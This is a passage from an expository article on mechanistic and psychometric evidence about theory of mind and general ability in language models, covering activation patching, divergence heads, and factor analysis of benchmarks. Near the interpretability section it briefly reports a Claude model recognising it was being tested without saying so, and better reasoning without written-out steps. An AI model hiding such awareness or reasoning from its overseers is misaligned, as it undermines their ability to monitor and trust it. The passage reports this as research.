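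A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A shopping list contains information about which pen the writer used, but the shopper doesn't use it. Similarly, a model's later layers may not use the activity that the probe relies on. The probe may also detect something that occurs alongside the belief rather than the belief itself. If Maxi is out of the room in every false-belief story, a probe for false beliefs could be detecting his absence.

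To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers need to change the model's activity and observe the answer, which is called a causal intervention. The most common kind is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two prompts and copy a piece of activity from one run into the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of copying activity from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activity probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers can also switch a head off, as Studdiford and Lupyan did, or steer the model by adding to its activity.

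### Tracking what each character knows

Prakash and colleagues used activation patching to study how language models answer questions about stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Nobody can see into the containers. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of them, or answer "unknown" if that character has no belief about it. Only 3 of the 15 models they tested were right more than 80% of the time both when the stories stated who could see whom and when they didn't. They concentrated on one of the three, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and on questions it answered correctly. They concluded that it finds the answer in four steps.

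1. It labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the bottle together with the label for beer.
3. When the question asks what Bob believes the bottle contains, it brings copies of Bob's and the bottle's labels to the end of the prompt. Attention heads match these copies with the labels stored at "beer" and retrieve the label "first drink".
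4. It matches "first drink" with the same label at "beer" and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each match a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, where one half is attached to the coat and the owner keeps the other half to collect the coat later.

The researchers tested the last step with a patch that they expected to produce an answer wrong for both stories. In the target story, the first drink mentioned is beer and the second is coffee, which is in Carla's cup. In the source story, Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. The researchers asked what Carla believes is in the cup and copied the activity at the final token from source to target. If this activity contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the target story and answer "beer".

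The model answered "beer" when the copied activity came from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when it came from layers after 56. So the final token first held a label for the right drink, and between layers 52 and 56 the model used that label to retrieve the word. A simple association between Carla and her drink would not explain the answer "beer".

When a story also says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model seems to create another label at that sentence. It later uses this label to retrieve information about Carla, so it can say what Bob believes is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues think that it retrieves Carla's order label, but they could not confirm this with stories that had only two characters.

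The lookbacks are a general procedure, since they work with many combinations of names, containers and drinks. But the prompts make the task easier than the Maxi story. They include the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and the stories specify who can observe whom. Each character is also either right about what a container holds or has no belief about it, so nobody has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears with BigToM, a more varied set of stories.

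Models use similar labels to track ordinary facts, such as which of two objects is green, so a lookback is not obviously specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues therefore tested whether models answer questions about beliefs in the same way as questions that have nothing to do with minds.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues' three possible explanations lead to different predictions about the parts of a model that produce its answers. If the model has memorised how false-belief stories usually go, those parts should be specific to such stories. If it has machinery specialised for reasoning about minds, those parts should work for beliefs but not for photographs. If it uses a general mechanism for outdated information, the same parts should work for both, and perhaps for computer programs too.

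The researchers wrote matching prompts in each domain.

| Domain | The information is out of date | The information is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives away. |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue. Bob then moves it. | Bob moves the truck. Someone then photographs it. |
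| Python code | The program makes a copy of a list, then changes an item in the original. | The program gives the list a second name, then changes an item. |

The questions ask where Alice would go to find the truck, where the photograph shows it, or which item is in a copied list or a list given a second name. The copy keeps the old item, but the second name refers to the same list, so it gives the new item. Sahin and colleagues call a mismatch between the information and the current facts a "divergence".

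They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. For each pair of prompts, they copied one head's output at the final token from the source to the target and calculated a mediation score:

score = [L*(predicted) − L*(correct)] − [L(predicted) − L(correct)]

L is the logit, the number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The star marks the run with the copied output. "Correct" is the right answer to the target prompt, and "predicted" is the answer the model should move towards if the head carries the information being tested. For example, if the predicted answer's logit is 6 below the correct answer's without the copied output and 2 below with it, the score is 4.

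The researchers chose prompts that separate heads that carry the answer from heads that signal that a belief is out of date. Suppose that in the source story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing, and in the target story it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. The correct answer is Elm Avenue in both, so copying a head that carries the answer from the source story to the target story changes nothing. But copying a head that signals that Alice's belief is out of date should push the model towards Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be in the target story. To find heads that carry the answer, the researchers used pairs of stories with the streets swapped but the same kind of belief.

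Different heads did the two jobs. The main divergence heads were in layers 29 to 35, and the main answer heads were in layers 36 to 46. The correlation between the two sets of scores across all the heads was only 0.21.

The researchers also used pairs in which both the divergence and the answer changed. A head's score in this test was close to the sum of its scores in the other two, with a correlation of 0.98 across heads. The correlation was 0.81 using the divergence scores alone and 0.72 using the answer scores alone. Gemma-2-27B showed almost the same pattern. Most heads had little effect in any of the tests, so these correlations mainly reflect a few dozen heads. But the match depended on the particular heads and not just their layers. With negative scores set to zero, the correlation was 0.97, and it never exceeded 0.45 when the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer.

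Many of the same heads signalled divergence in all three domains. Divergence scores on the belief prompts correlated at 0.76 with those on the photograph prompts and at 0.87 with those on the code prompts.

Sahin and colleagues tested whether the signal was interchangeable between domains. They measured the average difference in the outputs of 22 belief-divergence heads between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts in one domain, then added that difference while the model worked in another. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of the effect of adding a difference measured in the same domain.

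| Prompts | Difference from beliefs | Difference from photographs | Difference from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The difference taken from photographs worked slightly better on belief prompts than the difference taken from beliefs. Transfer to the other two domains was weaker, which suggests that the domains share only part of a mechanism.

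The divergence signal seems to influence which location the answer heads attend to. When the researchers removed the signal from the residual stream on false-belief prompts, those heads shifted their attention towards the truck's current location. But the model's answers usually stayed the same, so the signal can't be the only thing that affects them. Accuracy fell from 97% to 94%, and a random change of the same size had almost as much effect. Adding the signal on true-belief prompts affected the answers more clearly. Accuracy fell from 93% to 64%, compared with 86% after a random change.

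### The same comparison in people

Zaitchik designed the false-photograph task for children. Brain researchers later adopted it as a control for false-belief stories because it makes similar demands without involving beliefs. In an example from *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia photographs an ice cream van by a pond, and the van then moves to the market place. The reader has to say where the van is in the picture.

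Brain imaging with these tasks is a main source of evidence that people have specialised machinery for thinking about minds. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks* compared brain activity during the two kinds of story in 462 adults without autism. Several regions were more active during the belief stories, including the temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of each side of the brain. Researchers still use this comparison to locate regions involved in theory of mind, as in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026).

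The specialised interpretation is open to question. According to *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, researchers have linked the temporo-parietal junction to non-mental perspectives as well as mental ones. The tasks also differ in another way. The "false" photograph correctly shows where the van was when Julia took the picture, whereas someone with a false belief is wrong about where the van is now. This difference might explain some of the extra activity. Brain imaging, like a probe, can show that activity accompanies a task but not that the task depends on it.

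The seemingly conflicting results from people and models may be compatible, because the researchers used different methods. Brain researchers subtract brain activity during the photograph task from activity during the belief task, which removes whatever the tasks have in common, while Sahin and colleagues looked for what the tasks share. A system with a general mechanism for outdated information and something extra for beliefs could produce both results.

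To show that a model has a mechanism specific to beliefs, researchers would need to find attention heads that affect its answers about beliefs but not its answers about photographs. In Qwen, 49 heads had a statistically significant divergence score on the belief prompts, compared with 19 on the photograph prompts. These counts alone don't show that any head is specific to beliefs, because a head that passed the threshold on the belief prompts could have narrowly missed it on the photograph prompts.

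### Which explanations remain

Sahin and colleagues' results are strong evidence against rote recall. Memorised endings to false-belief stories would not explain why the same heads help the model keep track of items in a Python list, or why a signal taken from prompts about photographs changes its answers about beliefs.

A more abstract template could still explain the results. In all the belief and photograph stories, the correct answer is the first location mentioned when the information is out of date and the second when it is up to date. The heads might therefore signal which mention to use. Trott and colleagues varied the order of mention to exclude such rules, but Sahin and colleagues did not.

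They did check for it in code, by adding comments to the programs so that the token containing the answer stayed in the same position whether the program copied the list or renamed it. With this control, copying the divergence heads' outputs had effects about 89% to 99% as large as without it, so those effects did not depend on the answer's position. But a template could also be based on the order of events, such as "if the change came after the photograph, the copy or the departure, use the old value". A model could use that rule to answer correctly about the photographs, the code and most of the belief stories without representing anyone's beliefs.

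Models may also have belief-specific parts that these experiments could not detect. Sahin and colleagues copied activity only at the final token, after the model had processed the sentence saying that Alice could no longer see the truck. The model may have already inferred at that sentence that she would not know about the move. This inference is the step most specific to minds, because photographs and lists don't see anything. Copying one head at a time could also miss a part of the model if other parts do the same job.

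*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found that three models of about 3 billion parameters handled belief with a mechanism they also used for paintings and dreams. The models read short texts in which a cup was one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream or someone's belief. An intervention trained to control which colour a model gave in one kind of context also worked in others. But the texts stated the belief outright, as in "Alice believes the cup is green", so this study also did not test whether a model could infer the belief from what Alice had seen.

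*Mechanist* (2026) reports finding "belief heads" in models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Removing these heads reportedly made the models worse at belief tasks. But a head can matter for belief tasks without being specific to them, as Sahin and colleagues' divergence heads show. To show that a head is specific to beliefs, researchers would also have to show that removing it doesn't harm performance on matched photograph and code tasks.

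### An alternative route or the capacity itself

Models that used only general mechanisms to answer false-belief questions might still have theory of mind, depending on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure machinery specialised for minds, a general mechanism is another way to pass, so a pass is not evidence of the capacity. But if it is meant to measure the ability to reason about what others believe, the general mechanism could be part of how the model does so. By the standard that Millière and Rathkopf propose, a model could have this ability even if its mechanism differed from people's.

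People also use general abilities, such as memory and language, to answer a question about Maxi. Nobody treats these as alternative routes to the answer, because people combine them with an understanding of what Maxi saw. The divergence heads might play a similar supporting role. That depends on whether the model properly works out what Alice believes, from what she sees, hears and infers, before the heads signal that her belief is out of date.

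An altered story could help answer that question. Suppose Bob phones Alice to tell her he has moved the truck. If the model tracks what Alice knows, the divergence heads should no longer signal that her belief is out of date. If they still do, the model may be relying on the fact that she left before the truck moved. One of Sahin and colleagues' stories includes a similar call, in which Alice tells Jennifer that she has dyed her hair, but it does not separate these two explanations because neither version has a character who leaves before the change. Sahin and colleagues have not yet tested stories in which a character's belief changes repeatedly, or the more varied stories from ExploreToM. Researchers who measure a model's internal activity still need altered stories for which the possible explanations predict different activity.

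### Interventions that mislead

An intervention can change a model's answer in the expected way without revealing how the model normally produces it. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers copy only part of a component's activity. Researchers usually do this by choosing a direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers that make up the activity, and copying only the activity along it.

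Suppose a component's activity consists of two numbers, which are (1, 0) for the source prompt and (−1, 0) for the target prompt. Later layers don't use the first number. The second would affect the answer if it changed, but it is 0 for both prompts. Copying all of the source activity into the target therefore has no effect on the answer.

Now suppose a researcher copies only the activity along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

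patched activity = target + (v · source − v · target) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. The researcher might conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to tell the prompts apart, although the model normally doesn't use the second number for this. Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in a task about who gives something to whom. A trained direction made one part of the model seem to carry important information, although earlier researchers had found that this part contributed very little.

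*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that other researchers dispute that interpretation, and it offers a more general explanation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, a part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer in the opposite direction. In the example, copying the activity along the other diagonal would change the second number to −1, so the two effects cancel when the researcher copies everything.

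Training can favour such directions. In one small model, a direction trained to change the model's verdict on a film review had three times the effect of copying the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole state, rather than to produce the largest possible effect, most of the extra effect disappeared. They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state alongside that of any trained direction.

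The main studies of belief are less exposed to this problem. Prakash and colleagues got their results both when they copied a token's entire residual stream and when they copied only selected parts. Sahin and colleagues copied each head's whole output. Steele and colleagues trained their interventions to maximise the change in the answer, so the effects they report may be inflated, but they argue that an intervention overfitted to one kind of context would not be expected to control the answer in others.

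A different weakness of steering is that it can create activity that would never occur normally. To redirect the answer heads' attention, Sahin and colleagues added or subtracted four times the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts. In a separate check, this change left most of the model's answers to unrelated questions intact, but a smaller change would be better evidence of what the signal normally does.

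### How much of a model researchers can explain

These experiments cover simple stories and few models. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates and two models, and neither they nor Prakash and colleagues studied the strongest systems of 2026. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the leading closed models, because the developers don't release the parameters. Researchers also need a model that usually answers correctly, so the mechanism they find may not be the one a model uses when it fails.

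Two leading developers have moved away from trying to explain their models completely, even though they have full access to them. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned more to research that could help with AI safety within 18 months. One reason is a growing need to catch and investigate unwanted behaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

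Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that we can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, even in very large models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence that neurons have concise descriptions and predictable behaviour. Even so, explaining an answer about Maxi would require knowing how the many neurons involved work together.

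Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than examining its internal activity, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic has also developed a tool that translates internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. With this tool, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested but did not say so.

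A tool like this might show that a model recognises the Maxi story as a psychology test, but the model could recognise the test and still work out the answer. Researchers should also check the descriptions by other methods, because the tool is trained to produce descriptions that help reconstruct the model's activity, whether or not they are true.

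## Whether tasks that go together in people go together in models

Researchers can compare many models to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on another. Psychologists have long used this kind of evidence to decide which tests measure the same ability in people. Unlike interventions on internal activity, which examine one model at a time, this method requires only test scores, so researchers can also apply it to closed models.

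### Convergent and discriminant validity

If two tests measure the same capacity, subjects who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Suppose researchers gave many models four tests: stories about a moved object, stories about a mislabelled bag, stories about an out-of-date photograph, and arithmetic. The table shows invented correlations between the scores.

| | Moved object | Mislabelled bag | Photograph | Arithmetic |
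|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved object | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mislabelled bag | 0.70 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Photograph | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Arithmetic | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 |

The correlation of 0.70 between the two belief tests is evidence of convergent validity, and their lower correlations with the other tests are evidence of discriminant validity. If every correlation in the table were 0.70, the belief tests would correlate as strongly with arithmetic as with each other. Kearns (2025) makes the same point about mathematics benchmarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If those benchmarks correlate no more strongly with one another than with a geography quiz, their scores give no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

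The photograph test matters because of what Sahin and colleagues found inside Qwen. If models' scores on the belief and photograph tests correlated at 0.70, while the correlations with arithmetic stayed low, the two tests might measure how well a model keeps track of outdated information in general.

If the pattern in the table held for real models, it would show that the two belief tests share something that the other tests lack, which could be belief reasoning or a common plot. Trott and colleagues say that even in people, scores on different theory-of-mind tests often don't go together.

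### Explaining correlations with factors

With more than a few tests, the correlations become hard to read by eye. Factor analysis tries to explain them with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors:

x = Λη + ε

Here x is the list of one subject's test scores, measured from the average. The subject's values on the factors are η, and Λ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. The last term, ε, is whatever the factors don't explain, such as luck or the peculiarities of one test.

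Suppose two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor, with all variables standardized. If nothing else connects the tests, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers work backward from the observed correlations to the loadings that come closest to reproducing them.

The same arithmetic shows whether a group of tests has anything in common beyond a general factor. If the two tests actually correlate at 0.75, 0.19 is left over. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) checks the subject labels in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, this way. If "physics" is a distinct ability, physics questions should have larger leftover correlations with one another than with biology questions.

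A factor found in models would summarize which scores rise and fall together. Researchers choose a name for it, such as "reasoning", by looking at the tests that load on it, so the name's accuracy depends on how well they understand those tests.

### When a score means the same thing in two populations

Comparing the scores of people and models requires measurement invariance, which means that each test relates to the construct in the same way in both populations. The equation for one test, with its average written in, is:

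score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the score expected at an ability of zero on the chosen scale. Suppose zero is the average person's ability, and a reasoning test has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 10 in people. Ignoring error, a person who scores 60 is one unit above average. If models have an intercept of 60 because they saw some of the items in training, a model that scores 60 has the ability of an average person. If models instead have the same intercept as people but a loading of only 5, a model that scores 60 is two units above the average person.

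A factor analysis could find the same loadings in people and models even if their scores were not comparable, because adding 10 points to every model's score would leave all the correlations, and therefore the loadings, unchanged. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed for AI, warns that a test calibrated on people will produce a profile of scores for a model whether or not the loadings are the same in models.

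Researchers can compare people and models on individual items. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares six chatbots with human learners on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Testing experts developed the method to detect bias between demographic groups. It flags items that members of one group get right more often than equally able members of the other. But ability is usually estimated from total scores, so if training on the test had made every item easier for the models by the same amount, they would look more able.

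If invariance held, researchers could say that a model and a person with the same score had the same level of the construct, but not that both used the same computation. For example, the two methods of adding on a clock face give the same score on every sum.

### A general factor across 591 models

In people, scores on different cognitive tests nearly always correlate positively. The average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the largest factor, known as general intelligence or *g*, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in models.

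Researchers took scores from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and sorted 12 tests into four abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. The leaderboard listed 3,862 models, many of them slight variants of one another, and the researchers cut these down to 591. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

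The four human abilities did not appear as separate factors. A statistical model with those four factors under a general one gave impossible results, including negative variances. The structure that fitted had a general factor and a smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge. The table shows why. Each number is the average of the correlations Ilić and Gignac report between tests of two abilities, or between different tests of the same ability.

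| | Fluid reasoning | Mathematical knowledge | Reading | Specialised knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Specialised knowledge | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

If the groups of tests had discriminant validity, the largest number in each row would be on the diagonal. This is true only of the specialised knowledge row. The three reasoning tests correlated more strongly with tests of law, medicine and trivia than with one another. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, correlated at 0.45 with the elementary mathematics items in its own group and at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which the researchers had classed as a reading test.

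Four of the tests involving mathematics had only 29 to 53 items, and short tests are less reliable, which lowers their correlations. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities corrects for this. The correction raises the reasoning tests' average correlation with one another from 0.55 to 0.61, but it also raises their average correlation with specialised knowledge from 0.74 to 0.81.

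So the labels that work for people don't describe how these models differ. This may be partly because of how the tests were labelled, since nobody designed HellaSwag to test human fluid reasoning, and a psychologist might have sorted the tests differently.

Ilić and Gignac consider why the general factor was stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired, and half of the tests had more than 500 items, so the scores contained less random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human intelligence battery, and none measured spatial ability. But even the verbal tests in the standard Wechsler battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

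### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call the factor they found "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence". Gignac and Szodorai had earlier defined artificial intelligence as a system's capacity to complete tasks that are new to it. A model that has already learned the material or the test shows achievement instead. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor mostly reflects intelligence or achievement.

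The correlations don't show whether the tests measure ability or achievement, because both explanations predict them. Students who study harder tend to do better in both history and chemistry, even if studying has not made them better at solving unfamiliar problems. Similarly, a model trained on more textbooks would score higher in both law and medicine. Most of the 12 tests came from MMLU. Its questions and answers were already public, so developers could also have raised many of the scores together by training on them. Separating ability from achievement requires tests that the models have not been trained for.

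### Three neuropsychological tests

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger general factor in newer data. Across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, one factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. By the multiplication rule, that factor alone implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

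They then gave each of ten recent models adapted versions of three tests that neuropsychologists use to isolate particular abilities. In Raven's matrices, the subject works out the missing piece of a pattern. In the spatial working memory test, the subject searches boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly reopening any. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the subject discovers a matching rule from feedback and has to notice when it changes.

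Haznitrama and colleagues used an average of 11 benchmarks as a proxy for the general factor and compared the overall score with it. They also paired each test with an outside benchmark that seemed to need the same ability. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the correlations and the number of models.

| Test | Compared with | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
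|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three combined | Average of 11 benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Raven's matrices, as pictures | ARC-AGI-2, abstract grid puzzles | 6 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| Spatial working memory, as text | Questions about a long passage | 10 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Card sorting, as text | Switching between tasks | 10 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.76 |

The combined score rises with general performance, as we would expect if the general factor extends to these tests. The picture version of Raven's matrices, by contrast, had almost no correlation with the general average (0.09) but a high correlation with ARC-AGI-2, which is the pattern expected of a test with convergent and discriminant validity. But with only six models, the true correlation with ARC-AGI-2 could be almost anything above 0.20, and one unusual model could produce much of this pattern.

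The low correlation of 0.09 may also arise because the picture version partly measures how well a model reads images. The models did worse with pictures than with text on all three tests. An auxiliary demand that affects only some tests can make those tests seem to measure a separate ability.

For the other two tests, the evidence of convergent validity is weak. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the outside benchmarks are less demanding than the neuropsychological tests. That may be right, but the intervals are wide enough to include both a strong relationship and no relationship.

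### Which items people and models find hard

If people and models differed only in how much of a single ability they had, the same items should be harder for both. But the text version of Raven's matrices was easier than the picture version for models and harder for people. People averaged 81% on the picture version in earlier research, while nine people who tried Haznitrama and colleagues' text version averaged 43% with multiple-choice answers. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning, which by definition doesn't depend on the format. Even if they do, a person and a model with the same ability would be expected to score differently on the same version, so their scores on it can't be compared directly.

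The spatial memory test also seems to measure different things in people and models. The models always had a written history of their earlier moves, while people first did the test from memory. When people received the history too, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, which suggests that most of their difficulty had been in remembering. Some models did badly on the harder picture version even though they had the whole history. Haznitrama and colleagues also compared how scores varied across the different versions of the tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well as one person matches another, but the other eight models' patterns were either unrelated to it or opposite to it.

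Professional exams allow the same comparison with far more items. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested models on 839 questions from the January 2026 exams that Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists take to enter specialty training. The best score was 94.8%. Across the 828 questions with complete data, the share of people who answered a question correctly correlated at 0.40 with the share of model runs that did.

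Some of that disagreement is unavoidable because all 12 model configurations answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, and those answers can't be used to tell which questions are harder for models. García-Hidalgo therefore simulated models that shared the human scale of difficulty but were better by the same amount on every question. The simulation gave a correlation of 0.63 (range 0.59 to 0.66). The real correlation was well below that, so the models did not just perform like stronger human candidates. Questions with images, for example, were especially hard for them. García-Hidalgo notes that this does not make the exams invalid for people.

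### Size, training and family resemblance

If children aged 3 to 12 were tested on vocabulary, arithmetic and catching a ball, their scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. Few people would conclude that one ability explains both vocabulary and catching. A psychologist would compare children of the same age or include age in the analysis.

Differences in size could make scores on different tasks correlate across models, because larger models generally do better at almost everything, including the false-belief passages that Trott and colleagues gave to 41 models. In an earlier factor analysis that Kearns describes, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models' scores on 34 tasks. The largest factor, which they called comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kearns argues that factors like this mostly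 reflect size.

In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences its capabilities, and those capabilities determine its test scores, apart from measurement error. Kearns fitted it to results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, from the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used. The structured model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than a method based on the usual relationship between scale and performance.

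Size probably does not explain everything the tests have in common. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, which accounts for about 29% of its variation. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.73 with each other and at 0.54 with size. The formula for a correlation with a third variable held constant gives:

(0.73 − 0.54²) / (1 − 0.54²) = 0.62

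So two such tests would still correlate quite strongly among models of equal size. Much of the remaining correlation could come from the amount and quality of the training text, which parameter count does not measure.

Larger models may do better at everything because they have learned something general that helps with everything, so size and general ability are not necessarily competing explanations. Kearns's analysis shows that researchers can describe the scores without a dominant general factor once they include size, but it doesn't show how size improves the scores.

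Models are also not independent subjects. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and other people fine-tune it and publish their own versions. These versions share training data, strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, but two models derived from the same base model can have different names. Their results hardly changed when they removed fewer models and kept 1,599 or 2,415, which is some reassurance about near-copies, but these larger samples drew on the same families. In García-Hidalgo's study, the 12 configurations came from only four models with different settings and prompts.

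A few hundred related models may provide no more information than a few dozen unrelated ones, and the usual margins of error will be too small. Kearns adds that it is unclear what population a sample of models represents, because companies may release only the models that tested well, and the available models change quickly.

### How the choice of tests shapes the factors

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the chosen tests require. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests involved other minds, so no theory-of-mind factor could have appeared. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they describe as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A model that refuses many requests need not be more truthful, so there is less reason to expect a single factor in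 safety benchmarks than in tests of ability.

Even analyses of ability tests find different structures. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, concluded that a few factors captured most of the structure in 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions and found factors for quantitative reasoning, everyday procedures and resistance to misconceptions. The questions most strongly associated with these factors came mostly from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively. Ilić and Gignac had classed both GSM8K and HellaSwag as tests of fluid reasoning.

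When each factor corresponds to a single benchmark, the factor may reflect an ability or only the benchmark's format. In GSM8K, models write worked answers to arithmetic problems, and in HellaSwag they choose the best of four endings. To separate these explanations, researchers would need multiple-choice arithmetic problems and questions about everyday procedures that require worked answers.

The method also affects which factors a study reports. Many sets of factors usually fit the same correlations equally well, and researchers choose among them in a step called rotation. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* uses Varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to divide a general factor among several narrower ones. One study can therefore report a dominant factor and another several, even if their scores are consistent.

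### When response bias looks like a trait

Consistent answers to a personality questionnaire can be misleading. Many questionnaires include opposing items, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and someone who agrees with the first should tend to disagree with the second. Dorner and Kelava (2023) reported early evidence that language models often agree with both.

Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on 29 instruments covering personality and attitudes to risk. According to *GYROval* (2026), people's scores on oppositely worded items were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), as expected, but the models' scores were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, such as a tendency to choose high numbers, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers,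 compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

A questionnaire with only positively worded items would have hidden this. A model that tends to agree would agree with every item about being sociable, so the items would correlate strongly and appear to measure sociability reliably. It would also agree with every item about being organised, so separate traits would seem to go together. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that, on average across 37 models, 67% of the subscale pairs it checked were too strongly correlated to count as distinct, compared with 33% in people.

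Even if a model's scores on different tasks correlate the way people's do, that doesn't prove the tasks test the same capacities in the model, because models can learn the pattern from text. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* gave models real people's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict the same people's answers to six others. The predictions showed the same pattern of correlations found in people, but the correlations were stronger.

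Tests of ability have a similar weakness. A model that generally prefers the original location, as the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did after "thinks", would do well on many different false-belief stories, and a model with the opposite preference would do badly on all of them. Scores on different false-belief tests would then correlate strongly across models, and the tests would seem to measure the same ability. True-belief stories serve the same purpose as the oppositely worded items, because a preference that raises the score on one kind of story lowers it on the other.

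### Differences between subjects and processes inside them

A factor describes how subjects differ, and it doesn't have to correspond to anything inside any one of them. For example, newer computers tend to have faster processors, more memory and sharper screens. These features correlate across computers because manufacturers improve them at the same time, not because a single part produces them all. Developers also improve many of a language model's skills at the same time.

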